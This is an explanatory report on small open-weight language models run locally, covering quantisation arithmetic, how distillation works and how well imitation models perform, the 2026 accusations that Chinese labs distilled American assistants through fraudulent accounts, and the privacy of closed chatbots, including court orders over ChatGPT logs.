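# Small open-weight models as local alternatives to closed AI assistants: benefits, misuse risks and safeguards

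## What open-weight, small, distilled and local mean

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. These three are closed assistants, meaning that their makers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) keep the models on their own servers and users reach them through an app or a paid interface. Other makers, and sometimes the same ones, release models as files that anyone can download. Some of these models need a data centre, but others run on a laptop or phone, where they can do some of what a closed assistant does, such as drafting, summarising and simple programming, without an internet connection.

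The terms *open-weight*, *small*, *distilled* and *local* describe different things, and a model can fit one without fitting the others, though people often treat them as a set. A model is *open-weight* when anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It is *small* when it runs at usable speed on one consumer computer or phone. It is *distilled* when its maker trained it on the outputs of another model. *Local* use means running a model on a machine the user controls. These distinctions matter for the evidence because much of the policy debate is about open-weight models far too large for any home computer.

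### Weights, and how many bits each one takes

A language model is a very long list of numbers and a fairly short program that multiplies and adds them. During training, the developer repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicted the next token, and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes weights as the billions of numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge, and in everyday use "weights" and "parameters" mean the same thing. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is also stored in these numbers, so anyone who has the weights can change it.

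Model names usually give the parameter count: "8B" means 8 billion. The memory that the weights take up is then a multiplication:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly use 16 bits for each weight. At that precision, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB, which is all the memory many laptops have. Quantisation reduces this by storing each weight in fewer bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels. It usually rounds the weights in small blocks and keeps a scale factor for each block, so that the 16 levels cover only the range that the block uses. At 4 bits, the same model takes 4 GB, plus a little for the scale factors.

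The Chinese company Moonshot AI's model card for its largest model, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with weights already in a 4-bit format. By the same calculation, the weights take up 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or about 1.4 TB, which is 350 times the size of the 8B model. A top gaming graphics card has 32 GB of memory, so the weights alone would fill 44 of them. The 4-bit format also means that the main method for shrinking a model has already been used.

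The card's figure of 104 billion active parameters per token can mislead readers about how much memory Kimi K3 needs. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that most of its network is split into 896 "experts" and it uses only 16 of them for each token. This saves computation but not much memory, because the selection changes from token to token and all the experts have to stay loaded. Google makes the same point about its much smaller Gemma 4 26B A4B, which uses 4 billion parameters per token but has to load all 26 billion, taking up 14.4 GB at 4 bits.

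In practice, a model needs more memory than the multiplication gives. For the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, Google lists 17.5 GB at 4 bits where the formula gives 15.5, because it adds an allowance for whatever else loads with the weights. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, has a text part of about 28 billion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The smaller of the two "approximately 4-bit" files on the model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, is 16.8 GB, or 4.8 bits per weight, because formats of this type keep some weights at higher precision. The conversation also takes up memory, and more with every token of prompt and reply. Other programs need memory too. Lasn (2026), in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, tested Gemma 4 on a MacBook with 36 GB and found that other jobs left him 6 to 11 GB free. When he loaded a 10 GB model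 into that space, the laptop killed the compilers he was running.

Rounding also reduces quality somewhat. Meta reports an average loss of 1.0% over 15 benchmarks for the 16.8 GB file and 0.2% for a larger one of 19.7 GB. These are Meta's own measurements, and an average can hide a larger drop on one kind of task, but they suggest that careful 4-bit rounding does little harm, partly because developers now plan for it. In quantisation-aware training, which Google uses for its official compressed versions, the developer simulates the rounding during training so that the model learns weights that still work well after it.

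### How small is small

No parameter count separates small models from large ones. ITPro's *Are small language models finally having their moment?* puts small models at "millions to a few billion" parameters, but lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion, among the notable ones. OpenAI's announcement, reposted as *OpenAI releases gpt-oss*, says that model runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor, which is data-centre equipment. Defining small models by the hardware they need works better here, because the benefits and risks of local models both depend on what an ordinary person can run at home. The limit will shift as home computers improve. Desktops with 128 GB of memory already exist, and gpt-oss-120b, at roughly 60 GB in 4 bits, would fit on one.

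Some models are small enough for phones. Google lists 1.1 GB for the mobile build of its smallest Gemma 4 model, the E2B, which uses only 2 bits per weight in some layers. The "E" stands for "effective", because the model works with about 2 billion parameters in fast memory but also has large lookup tables. Those tables are why its ordinary 4-bit version takes 2.9 GB, rather than the 1 GB that 2 billion parameters would need.

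"Usable speed" can be put in numbers too. On a MacBook with Apple's M4 Max chip, Meta measured Muse Glimmer at 23.7 tokens a second, and on Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card at 74.9. The slower figure is still several times faster than most people read. The catch is that Muse Glimmer always reasons in hidden text before it answers, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning at the MacBook's rate mean a wait of almost a minute and a half. (An optional helper model that guesses ahead raises the MacBook's speed to 37.8.)

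### Where the four words come apart

Kimi K3 is open-weight, but for nearly everyone it is not local. Anyone may download the 1.4 TB model, but the copy of its model card on Dell's section of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 data-centre chips as the compatible machine. Most individuals will use it through Moonshot's paid interface, so their prompts will leave their own machines, as they would with a closed assistant. A local model doesn't have to be small, though, because an organisation with its own server room can run a large one. The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push* reported in October 2026 that the French company had launched its biggest open-weight model for firms that want to keep data on their own machines.

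Some Android phones run a closed model locally. Google builds Gemini Nano, a compact member of its closed Gemini family, into the phone's software for apps to use, but does not publish the weights for general use. A skilled owner might be able to extract the file, but has no say in which version is installed. Open and closed models can be closely related. In its *Gemma 4* announcement, Google invites Android developers to build on the open Gemma models now so that their apps will work with Gemini Nano 4 later.

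People are most easily misled about open models when the model runs on a rented computer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fits on a laptop, and Microsoft also offers it in its cloud, where the *gpt-oss-20b* page advertises the freedom "to use, modify, and deploy" it. The weights are the same in both places, but in the cloud the user's text travels to Microsoft's machines, which do the computing. Hugging Face rents out Muse Glimmer by the hour in the same way. So users can't tell where their text goes just from knowing that a website's chatbot uses an open model.

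Muse Glimmer also shows that distillation need not involve copying a rival. Meta distilled it from its own larger model, Muse Spark, which Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* described in August 2026 as available only through Meta's paid interface. Meta owned the teacher and decided what the student would learn. An imitation model is also distilled, but somebody else trains it on a closed assistant's outputs, with or without the assistant maker's consent, and does so without the teacher's weights or the original safety training.

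Distillation is also the one property of the four that an outsider often cannot check. Anyone can see whether a model can be downloaded, how big it is and which machine runs it, but its training history is known only as far as the maker discloses it. OpenAI's announcement says the gpt-oss models were trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and "techniques informed by" its most advanced internal models. Those techniques could include distillation, but the wording doesn't confirm it. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, is easy to confuse with distillation because it also produces a new model from an old one. Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2* presents a medical model that the company built on Gemma 4 and trained on clinical knowledge. That model starts from Gemma's weights, whereas a distilled student learns from its teacher's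 answers.

### Open weights and open source

Open-source software lets anyone read, use, change and share its source code. A model's weights file resembles a compiled program, which users can run and alter without seeing what went into making it. The closest equivalent to source code for a model is its training data together with its training code.

Makers and reporters use the terms loosely. Hugging Face's headline calls Muse Glimmer "open source", and its licence is a standard open-source one, Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, changes and redistribution. But Meta says only that the training data includes public data, data from third parties and information from Meta's own products, which is too little for anyone to rebuild or audit the model. Moonshot also calls Kimi K3 open-source, as Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports,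 although both the code and the weights come under a licence that Moonshot wrote itself. Fortune (2025) reported that experts considered the gpt-oss models hardly open because OpenAI was still withholding the data and methods behind its most advanced systems. That complaint concerns models OpenAI did not release. A more direct objection is that OpenAI also withheld gpt-oss's own training data.

Licences vary even within one company. In August 2026 Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 under Apache 2.0 but added limits to the licence of its larger Max model, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026). Small models are moving towards permissive licences. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* notes that earlier Gemma models did not use Apache 2.0, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing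 Muse Glimmer*, called Meta's switch a step up from its "janky" older licences. A licence determines what a user may lawfully do, but it can't technically restrict the use of weights that someone has already downloaded, so for misuse the availability of the weights matters more than the licence.

### The main small models in late 2026

Google has the widest range, from models for phones to models for powerful desktops, and in June it added the 12B size for laptops (Lacombe and Martins, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen models range from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters, so not all of them are small. *Qwen3.5 small models* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the four smallest. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters and needs 16 GB of memory (Jackson, *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019*, 2025). It is covered by a usage policy as well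 as the Apache licence (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The memory figures for Qwen are calculated at 4 bits per parameter, so the actual files will be somewhat larger.

| Model | Maker | Sizes (parameters) | Memory at about 4 bits | Licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Google | E2B, E4B, 12B, 26B A4B, 31B | 2.9, 4.5, 6.7, 14.4, 17.5 GB | Apache 2.0 | Google; The Decoder |
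| Qwen3.5 (small) | Alibaba | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B | 0.4, 1, 2, 4.5 GB | Apache 2.0 | Artificial Analysis |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 27B | 13.5 GB | Apache 2.0 | eWeek |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 21B | 16 GB machine | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | Jackson; OpenAI |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30B | 16.8 GB (text only) | Apache 2.0 | Meta |

This list is incomplete and will date quickly. Mistral also has a line of small models called Ministral. In one week of November 2026, the start-ups Thinking Machines, PrismML and Sarvam each released a model small enough for a laptop or a single chip, according to PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House*.

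Ollama and LM Studio are programs that download a model file, load it into memory and let the user chat with it without programming. Meta lists both among the ways to run Muse Glimmer. They can also make the model available to other software on the same machine, so an app written for a closed assistant's interface can often use the local model instead.

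## How distillation copies a model and how good the copy is

Distillation is one way a developer can make a local model good enough to replace a closed assistant. The developer collects prompts, runs them through a larger teacher model, and trains the local model, called the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs. How much of the teacher's output the developer can see varies from case to case.

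### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model generates each token by computing a score for every token in its vocabulary and turning the scores into probabilities. Anyone who holds the teacher's weights can read all of these probabilities, not just the output token, and train the student to match them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that the probabilities of the wrong answers carry much of what the teacher has learned. For example, an image classifier might give a photo of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. A student can learn from this difference that cars look more like trucks than like vegetables.

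The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. At one position in a text, with teacher probabilities p and student probabilities q, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then

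0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 = 0.0851

or about 0.085 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Training changes the student to reduce this divergence. It adjusts each token's score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, so here the first token's score goes up by 0.2 units and the other two go down by 0.1 each. If the trainer could move the three scores by those amounts, the student's probabilities would become about 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17, and the divergence would fall to 0.036. Real training is slower because it changes the weights, which also moves the scores in other contexts.

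Hinton and colleagues wrote their loss as a cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ × ln(qᵢ), rather than as a KL divergence. The two differ only by the teacher's entropy, which the student can't change, so training on either one has the same effect on the student. In the example the cross-entropy is 0.887 nats, 0.802 from the teacher's entropy and 0.085 from the divergence.

They also added a temperature, T, which divides every score before it is converted to a probability. A confident teacher gives wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that the differences between them barely affect the loss. Their example is a handwritten 2 that the teacher gives a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. At T = 20, those two answers get roughly 0.5 and 0.35 times the weight of the correct one, which is enough for the student to learn from. The student trains at the same temperature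 and then runs at T = 1.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller student network made 146 when trained normally. The student made 74 when it also had to match the teacher's probabilities at T = 20. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they raised the one number that controls how readily the student answers "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. They used the test set to choose the size of that adjustment, which inflates the figure slightly, but the student still learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

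Trainers of language models apply the same loss at every position in a text. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues gave equal weight to the KL term and the ordinary loss on reference answers. They distilled models of 7 to 9 billion parameters into models of 2 to 3 billion, using four gaming graphics cards. They were studying whether the student's refusals survive distillation, which is separate from its ability. Their teachers all had to be open-weight models because the KL term requires the teacher's full list of probabilities.

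### Learning from text alone

A closed assistant's interface normally returns text without the token probabilities, so an outsider sees only which token the teacher picked. In the example above, the teacher would pick the first token seven times in ten, and the student's loss would be −ln(0.5), or 0.693 nats. One time in ten it would pick the third token. The loss would then be −ln(0.2), or 1.609 nats, and training would push the student towards a token to which the teacher assigned a low probability.

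If the outsider could sample the same passage many times, these losses would average out to 0.887 nats, the same cross-entropy as before. Text-only distillation therefore has the same target as the original method, but its training signal is noisier. In practice each passage comes up about once, so the student trains on one draw instead of the whole distribution. Hinton and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer the full probabilities, because they carry more information per example and the student often needs much less data.

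Text still has a practical advantage because a trainer can use any teacher's text to train any student. The KL sum, at least in its simple form, requires the two models to share a vocabulary.

### Alpaca and the imitation models of 2023

An early example from Stanford shows how little the text-only method can cost. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They gave samples of these to text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, and had it write 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on the generated examples took three hours on eight data-centre graphics processors and cost less than $100.

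Five of Alpaca's developers compared its answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result surprised the developers, who cautioned that the test was small. They also noticed that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher, for example naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it was until 1974. They later took down their public demo because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

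Other groups soon made similar claims, and the makers of one model, Vicuna, said it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by training imitation models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Users had posted most of these conversations online, so the researchers did not have to query ChatGPT for them. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model wrote them. They judged roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

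The benchmarks told a different story. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge drawn from Wikipedia, training on the broad mix of conversations made the models worse:

| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | – | – |

Scores on coding and general knowledge didn't improve either, but the imitation models did get better at copying ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The imitation model's answers also matched ChatGPT's in length and tone. The crowd workers apparently rewarded this similarity, as did GPT-4 as a judge. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model explain a technical point about machine learning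 in the same confident format, but the imitation model's explanation is entirely wrong.

Gudibande and colleagues' explanation was that a model learns facts in pre-training, the long first stage in which it is trained on a large part of the web, while fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to present them. Their imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than pre-training data. They also repeated other researchers' warning that copying a better model can do harm, because a student trained to give answers it has no basis for learns to guess.

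The last column of the table is the exception. For that run, ChatGPT generated about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of the test. Training only on those closed 7 of the 11 points between the 13B model and ChatGPT. So in 2023 an outsider could copy one narrow skill but not the whole assistant, at least with the weak base models then available. Using a bigger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

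### Distilled reasoning models since 2025

Since then the base models have improved a great deal, and so has the material that students learn from. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If the teacher's steps are visible, the student gets hundreds or thousands of tokens of worked solution from each question instead of a few words of answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that it had trained in this way on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1.

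Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collected scores in August 2025 for these models and others that fit on one gaming graphics card. GPQA Diamond, in the table below, is a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers a wider range of subjects.

| Model | Parameters | Released | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33B | September 2024 | 47 | 70 |
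| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 33B | January 2025 | 62 | 74 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May version) distilled into Qwen3 8B | 8B | May 2025 | 61 | 74 |
| Hunyuan-4B (Tencent) | 4B | August 2025 | 61.1 | 51.9 |
| Hunyuan-7B (Tencent) | 7.5B | August 2025 | 60.1 | 57.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 22B | August 2025 | 62 | 74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | not public | October 2024 | 60 | 77 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | not public | August 2025 | 85 | 87 |

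The distilled 32B model scores 15 points higher than the ordinary one on GPQA but only 4 points higher on MMLU-Pro. This fits the 2023 explanation quite well. A student model can learn from examples to work through a problem in steps, and this helps immediately if the base model already knows enough science. It helps less on questions that depend on knowing a fact. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though, since the two models were fine-tuned differently and only one writes out its reasoning at length.

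### How far small models trail, and on what

Epoch AI concluded from scores like these that one top gaming card, at under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA, for example, LG's 32B EXAONE 4.0 scored 74 in July 2025, against 75 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Epoch AI added that the makers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

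That estimate is now more than a year old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its publications on the subject through October 2026, has no later figure for consumer hardware. The newer entries cover open-weight models of any size and put their lag behind the closed frontier at four months on average since January 2026, about seven months in reading photos of furniture assembly, and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compares the four-month gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Models like Kimi K3, which is too large for any home computer, set these records, so the figures are a poor guide to models that run on a laptop. A small model presumably trails by more than the best open model, but how much more in late 2026 is unclear.

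Public benchmarks may also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post by people who run a private benchmark called WeirdML, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It concluded that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If the same were true of small models, which the comparison wasn't designed to show, Epoch AI's 6-to-12-month gap would become roughly one to two years. The post also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and that faults in the hosting can lower a model's score, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

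The small models' clearest weakness in the 2025 data is breadth of knowledge. Hunyuan-4B matches the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA but scores 25 points lower on MMLU-Pro. A 7.8-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi shows the same pattern, with 60.6 on GPQA and 58.6 on MMLU-Pro. A likely reason is that a model with 4 billion weights can store fewer facts than one with hundreds of billions. The 8B model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 doesn't fit this, since it scores as high on MMLU-Pro as gpt-oss-20b. That is one row in a table that mixes figures from several sources, so I wouldn't put much weight on it, but it does suggest that size isn't the whole explanation.

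Small models are also weaker on the hardest questions. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in the same week as GPT-5, and it scored 62 on GPQA against GPT-5's 85. Both benchmarks are short exams that don't test long jobs, such as working through a large codebase. On those jobs, a local model also has to fit the growing conversation into memory, and the reasoning that raised its exam scores makes it slow. Newer small models such as Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer have probably narrowed some of these gaps.

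### The 2026 accusations

Developers of closed assistants now hide or summarise their models' reasoning, partly so that competitors can't train on it. American AI companies say that Chinese ones have tried hard to get it anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax.

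Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the developers gained access through resellers that spread requests across many accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the alleged distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which would supply the worked steps that the interface hides. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that it could use the grades as rewards in training. This goes beyond copying answers, and Gudibande and colleagues had noted that their own test left out training with the teacher's feedback.

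A larger accusation followed in June. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a letter to two US senators in which Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. They allegedly used almost 25,000 accounts, each averaging about 26 exchanges a day. One account at that rate wouldn't look unusual, which may be why Anthropic says it looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at the same skill.

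OpenAI made similar claims about Moonshot in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The same month, the US National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling models, according to EconoTimes (2026, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*).

These remain allegations. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its February attributions, based on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but outsiders can't check the underlying records. The same is true of a later claim, from anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI trained new models on the outputs of OpenAI's flagship. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published server logs or training data, and that a resemblance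 between two models' answers doesn't prove that one learned from the other.

The accused firms have said little. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, IBTimes UK reports. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters or to the Chinese state-run Global Times. In the Global Times article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, quoted no reply from the three firms named in February. He reported considerable scepticism online, where commenters pointed out that Anthropic had itself faced accusations over how it collects data,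 including a case over scraping Reddit. He also noted that in September 2025 Anthropic settled a lawsuit for $1.5 billion with authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

### The case that distillation is ordinary

Tian is right that distillation is common. Anthropic's February post calls it "widely used and legitimate" and says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. Wildeford and Bearman, who support sanctions against the Chinese firms in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, point out that OpenAI and Google Cloud sell official distillation services. Researchers and small companies also use distillation to get a cheap model for one task. When US officials raised the matter in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting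 against intellectual property theft, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about access and permission. Anthropic complains that its competitors used false accounts and broke its terms of service, and one can accept this complaint without thinking that training on another model's outputs is wrong in itself. Alpaca's makers faced a milder version of the problem. OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models, which they gave as one reason for restricting Alpaca to academic research. Whether such terms have any legal force is for lawmakers and courts to decide.

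People also disagree about how much the copying achieves. Anthropic claims that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. Wildeford and Bearman call the size of the transfer unclear and disputed, because a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with the rest of a student's training and don't always improve it. One reader objected in the comments that the article treats capabilities as easy to copy, which he thinks the evidence doesn't support.

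The 2023 experiments give some reason to take the claims seriously. Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning, and imitation worked for Gudibande and colleagues when the targets were narrow. Even at 500 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would come to 8 billion tokens, more than 50 times the largest set Gudibande's team trained on. But the number of exchanges measures only what someone collected, not how much of it went into training or what difference it made.

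The link to small models is weaker still. DeepSeek and Moonshot are best known for models far too big for a home computer. Alibaba does make small models, but Reuters' account of the letter doesn't identify any Qwen model that Alibaba trained on Claude's answers. The Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents, published in The Straits Times, gives more direct evidence. It describes companies and universities using OpenAI's models and other US tools to produce training data for smaller systems, including Qwen models. Reuters reports that this can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities but can preserve selected skills in a system cheaper to run.

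## What running a model locally does for privacy

People who recommend local models for privacy usually reason in four steps:

1. Anything a user types into a closed assistant reaches the company that runs it.
2. That company may store the text, train on it, let staff read it, lose it in a breach, or have to hand it to a court.
3. A model running on the user's own machine involves no such company.
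4. So whatever the user types into a local model is private.

Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, argues roughly that running a model locally protects privacy because it removes the provider. A closed assistant computes its answers on the provider's servers, so the provider has to receive the prompt. Claims about what the provider might do with the text need evidence. Running a model locally does remove the provider, but the conclusion is too strong because other parties might also read what the user typed.

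### What providers store, train on and read

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford examined the consumer chatbots of six American companies. They read 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six companies train on users' chats by default. The table gives their reading of the policies.

| Company | Trains on chats by default | Clear way to opt out | How long it keeps chats |
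|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified in writing | Not specified | Indefinitely |
| Anthropic | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes | 30 days after opting out of training, otherwise 5 years |
| Google | Yes | Yes | 18 months by default, 3 years if a reviewer has seen them |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Indefinitely |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not indefinitely |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Indefinitely |

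Two of these entries are uncertain. Amazon's written policy doesn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. For Google, they list a way to opt out in their table but call it unclear in their text. They found that every company appears to keep some chats indefinitely, whatever its general retention rule, mostly for safety investigations and quality checks. The terms also change often. Anthropic used to train only on the chats of users who had opted in, and OpenAI updated its *US privacy policy* (2026) in May.

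In its Gemini privacy notice of May 2026, Google (2026) tells users that human reviewers, including some who work for outside contractors, see some of their data, and asks them not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. King and colleagues also cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw information that identified customers, and the reporters were able to identify at least one person by name from the chats they received.

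Chats have also become public without a breach. OpenAI at one point let search engines index ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, then removed the feature after a backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon's chatbot also opens shared chats to search engines, though without the user's name. A breach could be much worse because it could expose chats that nobody chose to share, and companies that keep chats longer have more for attackers to steal.

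Most of this applies to consumers. King and colleagues found that companies typically exclude business customers' chats from training unless the customer agrees. So the privacy gain from a local model depends on what it replaces, and is largest for someone using a free account with default settings.

### The court orders over ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The litigation has produced two orders about users' chats, and people often confuse them.

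In the first order, issued in the spring of 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang required OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, as well as most customers of the paid interface for developers. OpenAI normally erases a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it, but the order required it to keep deleted chats too. The order did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose prompts OpenAI never stores. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June (Rubenfeld and Whitford, *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*, 2025).

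The duty ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and must go on preserving the logs of accounts linked to website domains that the publishers named. Blankvoort's January 2026 article cites a duty to keep ChatGPT conversations indefinitely as the worst example of closed providers' practices, but the general duty had ended more than three months earlier.

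The second order required OpenAI to hand over chats. The publishers first asked for 120 million logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a 20 million sample, according to Andrew Lee's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), a law firm's account of the dispute. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang refused because the other conversations could also show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers, which bears on OpenAI's fair use defence. OpenAI objected that it knew of no court "ordering wholesale production of personal information at this scale", according to its letter, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

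Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but thought these were adequately protected by the reduced size of the sample, OpenAI's removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the plaintiffs could do with the material. He distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls in an earlier case because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. That reasoning would apply to any closed assistant. OpenAI has complied, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* notes that Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its own users' conversations in another case.

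The 20 million conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). They therefore came from OpenAI's existing records, not from the logs it saved under the preservation order. OpenAI says it has not handed those logs to anyone.

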